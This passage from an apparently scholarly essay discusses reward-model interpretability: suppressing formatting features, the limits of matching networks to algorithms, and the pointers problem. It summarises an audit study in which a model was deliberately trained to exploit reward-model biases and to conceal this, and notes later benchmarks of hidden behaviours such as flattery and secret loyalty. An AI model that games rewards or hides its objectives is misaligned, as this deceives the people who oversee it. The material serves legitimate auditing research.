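Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 7.3 percentage points on average and improved for all six models. Accuracy on the easy ones fell by 5.1 points, as expected when a model loses a shortcut that had been giving it the right answer. Because the change in the output is specific to formatting, this is good evidence that the reward models were using these features, as Harding's second condition requires.

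The reward models were evidently using other stylistic cues too. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison. Suppressing ten features for asterisks and headings narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the dependence on style remained. Accuracy on the hard comparisons was still only slightly better than guessing. RM-Bench also varies how detailed the answers are, and suppressing those features would presumably do little to reduce the effect of detail.

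The sparse autoencoder seemed to matter. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, directly subtracting the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers. For one reward model, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard comparisons but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy ones, because the model's bias toward formatting had become a bias against it. Overall accuracy across the six models fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the average difference mixing formatting with content.

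These results come from fixed sets of answers, so Lamparth and colleagues' objection to other corrections applies here too, and a policy trained on the corrected scores might pick up a different bad habit. The method also needs pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature. Removing asterisks from an answer is easy, but it would be much harder to produce pairs that differ only in whether the answer is true, with no clue in the tone or amount of detail.

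### An audit of a model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them which feature to look for. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and memos describing these mistakes, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

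This is a deliberate version of the confusion between what is good and what gets rewarded. But the 47 bad habits could come from a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly, or they could be 47 separate habits. The researchers distinguished the two by watching the model's behaviour in new cases. It also exploited the five mistakes that they had described to it but never rewarded it for exploiting. When they gave it a news article claiming that reward models give high scores to code blocks, it tended to put code blocks in answers that didn't need them, more than when the article attributed a preference to somebody else, such as mathematicians. So the correct answer used to judge internal methods in this study came from tests of behaviour and from knowing how the model was trained.

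The teams didn't know any of this. They had to explain why the model had the odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders, and answers the team had begun for the model | 31 |
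| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Answers the team had begun for the model, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

One researcher on Team 1 entered a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about the biases of reward models, and the training texts that activated it most were the invented articles. Team 3 never looked inside the model. It wrote the beginning of a secret note in the model's voice, about what the model should remember not to mention, and let the model continue it. Some continuations mentioned chocolate or reward models, and others mentioned an invented Oxford study on the subject.

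Marks and colleagues are careful not to treat this as a victory for internal evidence. They later searched the training data for text similar to Team 1's sentence, using a small language model that had no access to the audited one. One of the invented articles was the 20th closest match. The feature may therefore have responded to the subject of the sentence rather than to anything the model was hiding. All three successful teams also had the training data, in which one text in 10,000 described the biases outright. The training data for a real reward model would probably not include articles explaining its biases.

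Sparse autoencoders found some things that the search missed. Given a transcript in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, the search usually failed, because recipes don't resemble articles about AI, but the features about reward models still became active. Two of these features were also active at the start of the assistant's turn in over 90% of ordinary conversations, which suggests that information about the biases was present even when nobody had asked about them. It is less clear whether the model was using this information. Strengthening these features made some of the biased behaviours less likely, and the researchers didn't understand why.

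Four teams of different sizes are too few for a comparison of methods. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the model that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues then built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and replaced the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 (*AuditBench*, 2026). The agent had ten guesses per model, and at least one was right 35.5% of the time when it could only talk to the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used no internal evidence, only a second model that wrote many varied openings for the model under study to complete as plain text.

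Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Some internal methods helped when the model had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had fairly weak training in secrecy. In those models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The gains didn't extend to models that had learned the behaviour from examples or had stronger training in secrecy. The results were limited partly because the agent sometimes ignored a useful tool or couldn't tell a real clue from noise. It also saw sparse autoencoder features only for 50 general prompts, whereas Team 1 had chosen its own sentence. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, but for now, an internal audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

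### Matching any network to any algorithm

The most ambitious use of interventions is to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm first checks whether the fingers touch the object on both sides, stores the answer as a variable, and then computes the score from it. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they run the network on two clips and copy the part of the activations that supposedly stores the variable from the second run into the first. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every swap.

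A match between a network's internal states and the steps of an algorithm is evidence of how the network reaches its answers only if the map between them is limited in complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for the task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

This is roughly because the map is doing the algorithm's work, and the network supplies little more than a code for the input. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up what the algorithm would have stored for it. Another assumption is that the right activations could make the network produce any possible output. The map can then also translate the swapped variable back into activations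 that produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that still had random weights and so had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a flexible map, the models matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps.

For the grasping robot, this means that someone could match the same reward model to an algorithm that checks the grip and to one that checks the appearance of a grip, as long as both give the model's scores. We looked inside the model because the record of behaviour fitted too many concepts, but the quus problem recurs there because the activations fit too many algorithms.

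The map can be restricted, and most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't act as lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem doesn't arise with linear maps. A match is then evidence about the model, because an arbitrary algorithm usually won't match.

The best reason to use linear maps is that each layer of a typical language model starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so the next layer can easily use any information that a linear map can extract. There is also a good deal of evidence that many human concepts correspond to directions in the activations. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match gets simpler as a model trains, which suggests that simple maps pick up structure created by training.

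The restriction is still an assumption about networks, and it has exceptions. Layers also perform nonlinear steps, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks seem to store concepts in more complicated ways. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we shouldn't expect one answer, since a single network may use several formats at once. If so, a linear map could find the states in one format and miss those in another.

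The limits of linear tools matter more for certification than for ordinary research. A scientist who finds a linear state for *being grasped*, and shows that the score depends on it, has learned something about the network. Someone who wants to certify the network also has to show that no rival concept affects the score, and linear tools can miss a concept stored in another way. Allowing more complicated maps would detect more rival concepts, but it would also make it easier to detect ones that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

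Unlike Lewis's appeal to natural properties, this assumption is one that experiments can test. If a linear map describes how the network works, it should predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to construct it. If it keeps doing so for new objects and new kinds of clip, that supports the map as it would any scientific hypothesis. This is not proof, but it is better than an unsupported preference for simple maps.

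### Having a concept and being governed by it

A language model trained on millions of descriptions of hands, conjuring tricks and camera angles may well represent both real and apparent grasps before it gets any feedback. If so, feedback only has to make the score depend on the right one of these two concepts.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is

score = a × (whether the object is held) + b × (whether it looks held)

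where training sets a and b. If every object that looks held in the training clips is held, and the reverse, then only the sum a + b affects the training scores. With a = 1 and b = 0, the model has learned to reward real grasps. With a = 0 and b = 1, it has learned to reward appearances, and it would give full marks to the empty hand. Both settings fit the feedback perfectly, as does an even split. A probe would find *being grasped* in the model in all three cases, so finding it there is no comfort. An intervention on each state would show which setting training had reached.

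With fooled raters the situation is worse, because their choices favour b, however well the model represents the grip.

John Wentworth calls the task of picking out the right target the pointers problem. What people want mostly depends on things they infer, such as whether the hand is holding the object, and only rarely on the pixels they see. A model might contain nothing that corresponds to such a thing. Even if it does, someone still has to specify that thing and nothing else, which the feedback for the grasping robot failed to do.

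One objection is that this conflates two problems, specifying a concept and getting a system to act on it. We could agree completely with an alien about what happiness is, and the alien might still not care whether anyone was happy. Wentworth accepts that a good specification doesn't by itself make a system follow it, and uses "the pointers problem" to mean only the specifying. The distinction seems right, and feedback is awkward because a rater's choice is supposed to both indicate which concept she means and make the model act on it.

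Marks and colleagues built a model that had the concept of a mistaken reward but pursued mistaken rewards anyway. When asked directly about the Oxford study, it could list all 52 biases as *errors* that reward models make.

If engineers could find the state for *being grasped*, they might connect the reward to it directly and skip the comparisons. To find it, they would still need some correctly labelled cases, and those labels couldn't come from the fooled raters. The policy would also train against the new reward, and could learn to put the hand in positions that activate the state without a grip, much as the robot in the feeding task learned to move the spoon where the reward model overrated it.

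### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Networks may end up with much the same concepts however people train them. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks get more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world that produced their data. If so, and if human concepts are part of that shared model, we would have less reason to worry about strange rivals like quus.

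As part of their evidence, the researchers compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. For each captioned picture, they checked whether its nearest neighbors in the image network matched its caption's nearest neighbors in the language network. Better language models matched the image networks more closely. But the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the researchers left open whether that counted as a lot.

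Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in 2026 that part of the trend comes from how researchers measure it, because larger networks get higher similarity scores even when they share nothing. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement about overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. The two kinds of skull-drawing network are also some evidence against the hypothesis, since they had the same output but organised it very differently. However, there is far less reason to expect convergence in networks that draw one picture than in networks trained on much of the internet.

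Sun and colleagues found the formatting features in one reward model and suppressed the same features in five others. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose in all five. This result adds little support for convergence, because all six models came from the same family of Llama models and probably inherited the features rather than developing them separately. The models also relied on the features to different degrees. In Tulu, one of the five, suppressing them raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on the easy ones from 91.9% to 54.2%, and the model got worse overall.

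Convergence would therefore be most useful for ruling out concepts that no network would learn. It is much less useful for ruling out *looking grasped*, which any good model of the world should include. Agreement between networks about which pictures are close neighbours does not help either, because a hand holding a parcel and an empty hand posed in front of one look almost the same, and every network trained on such pictures might represent them as similar.
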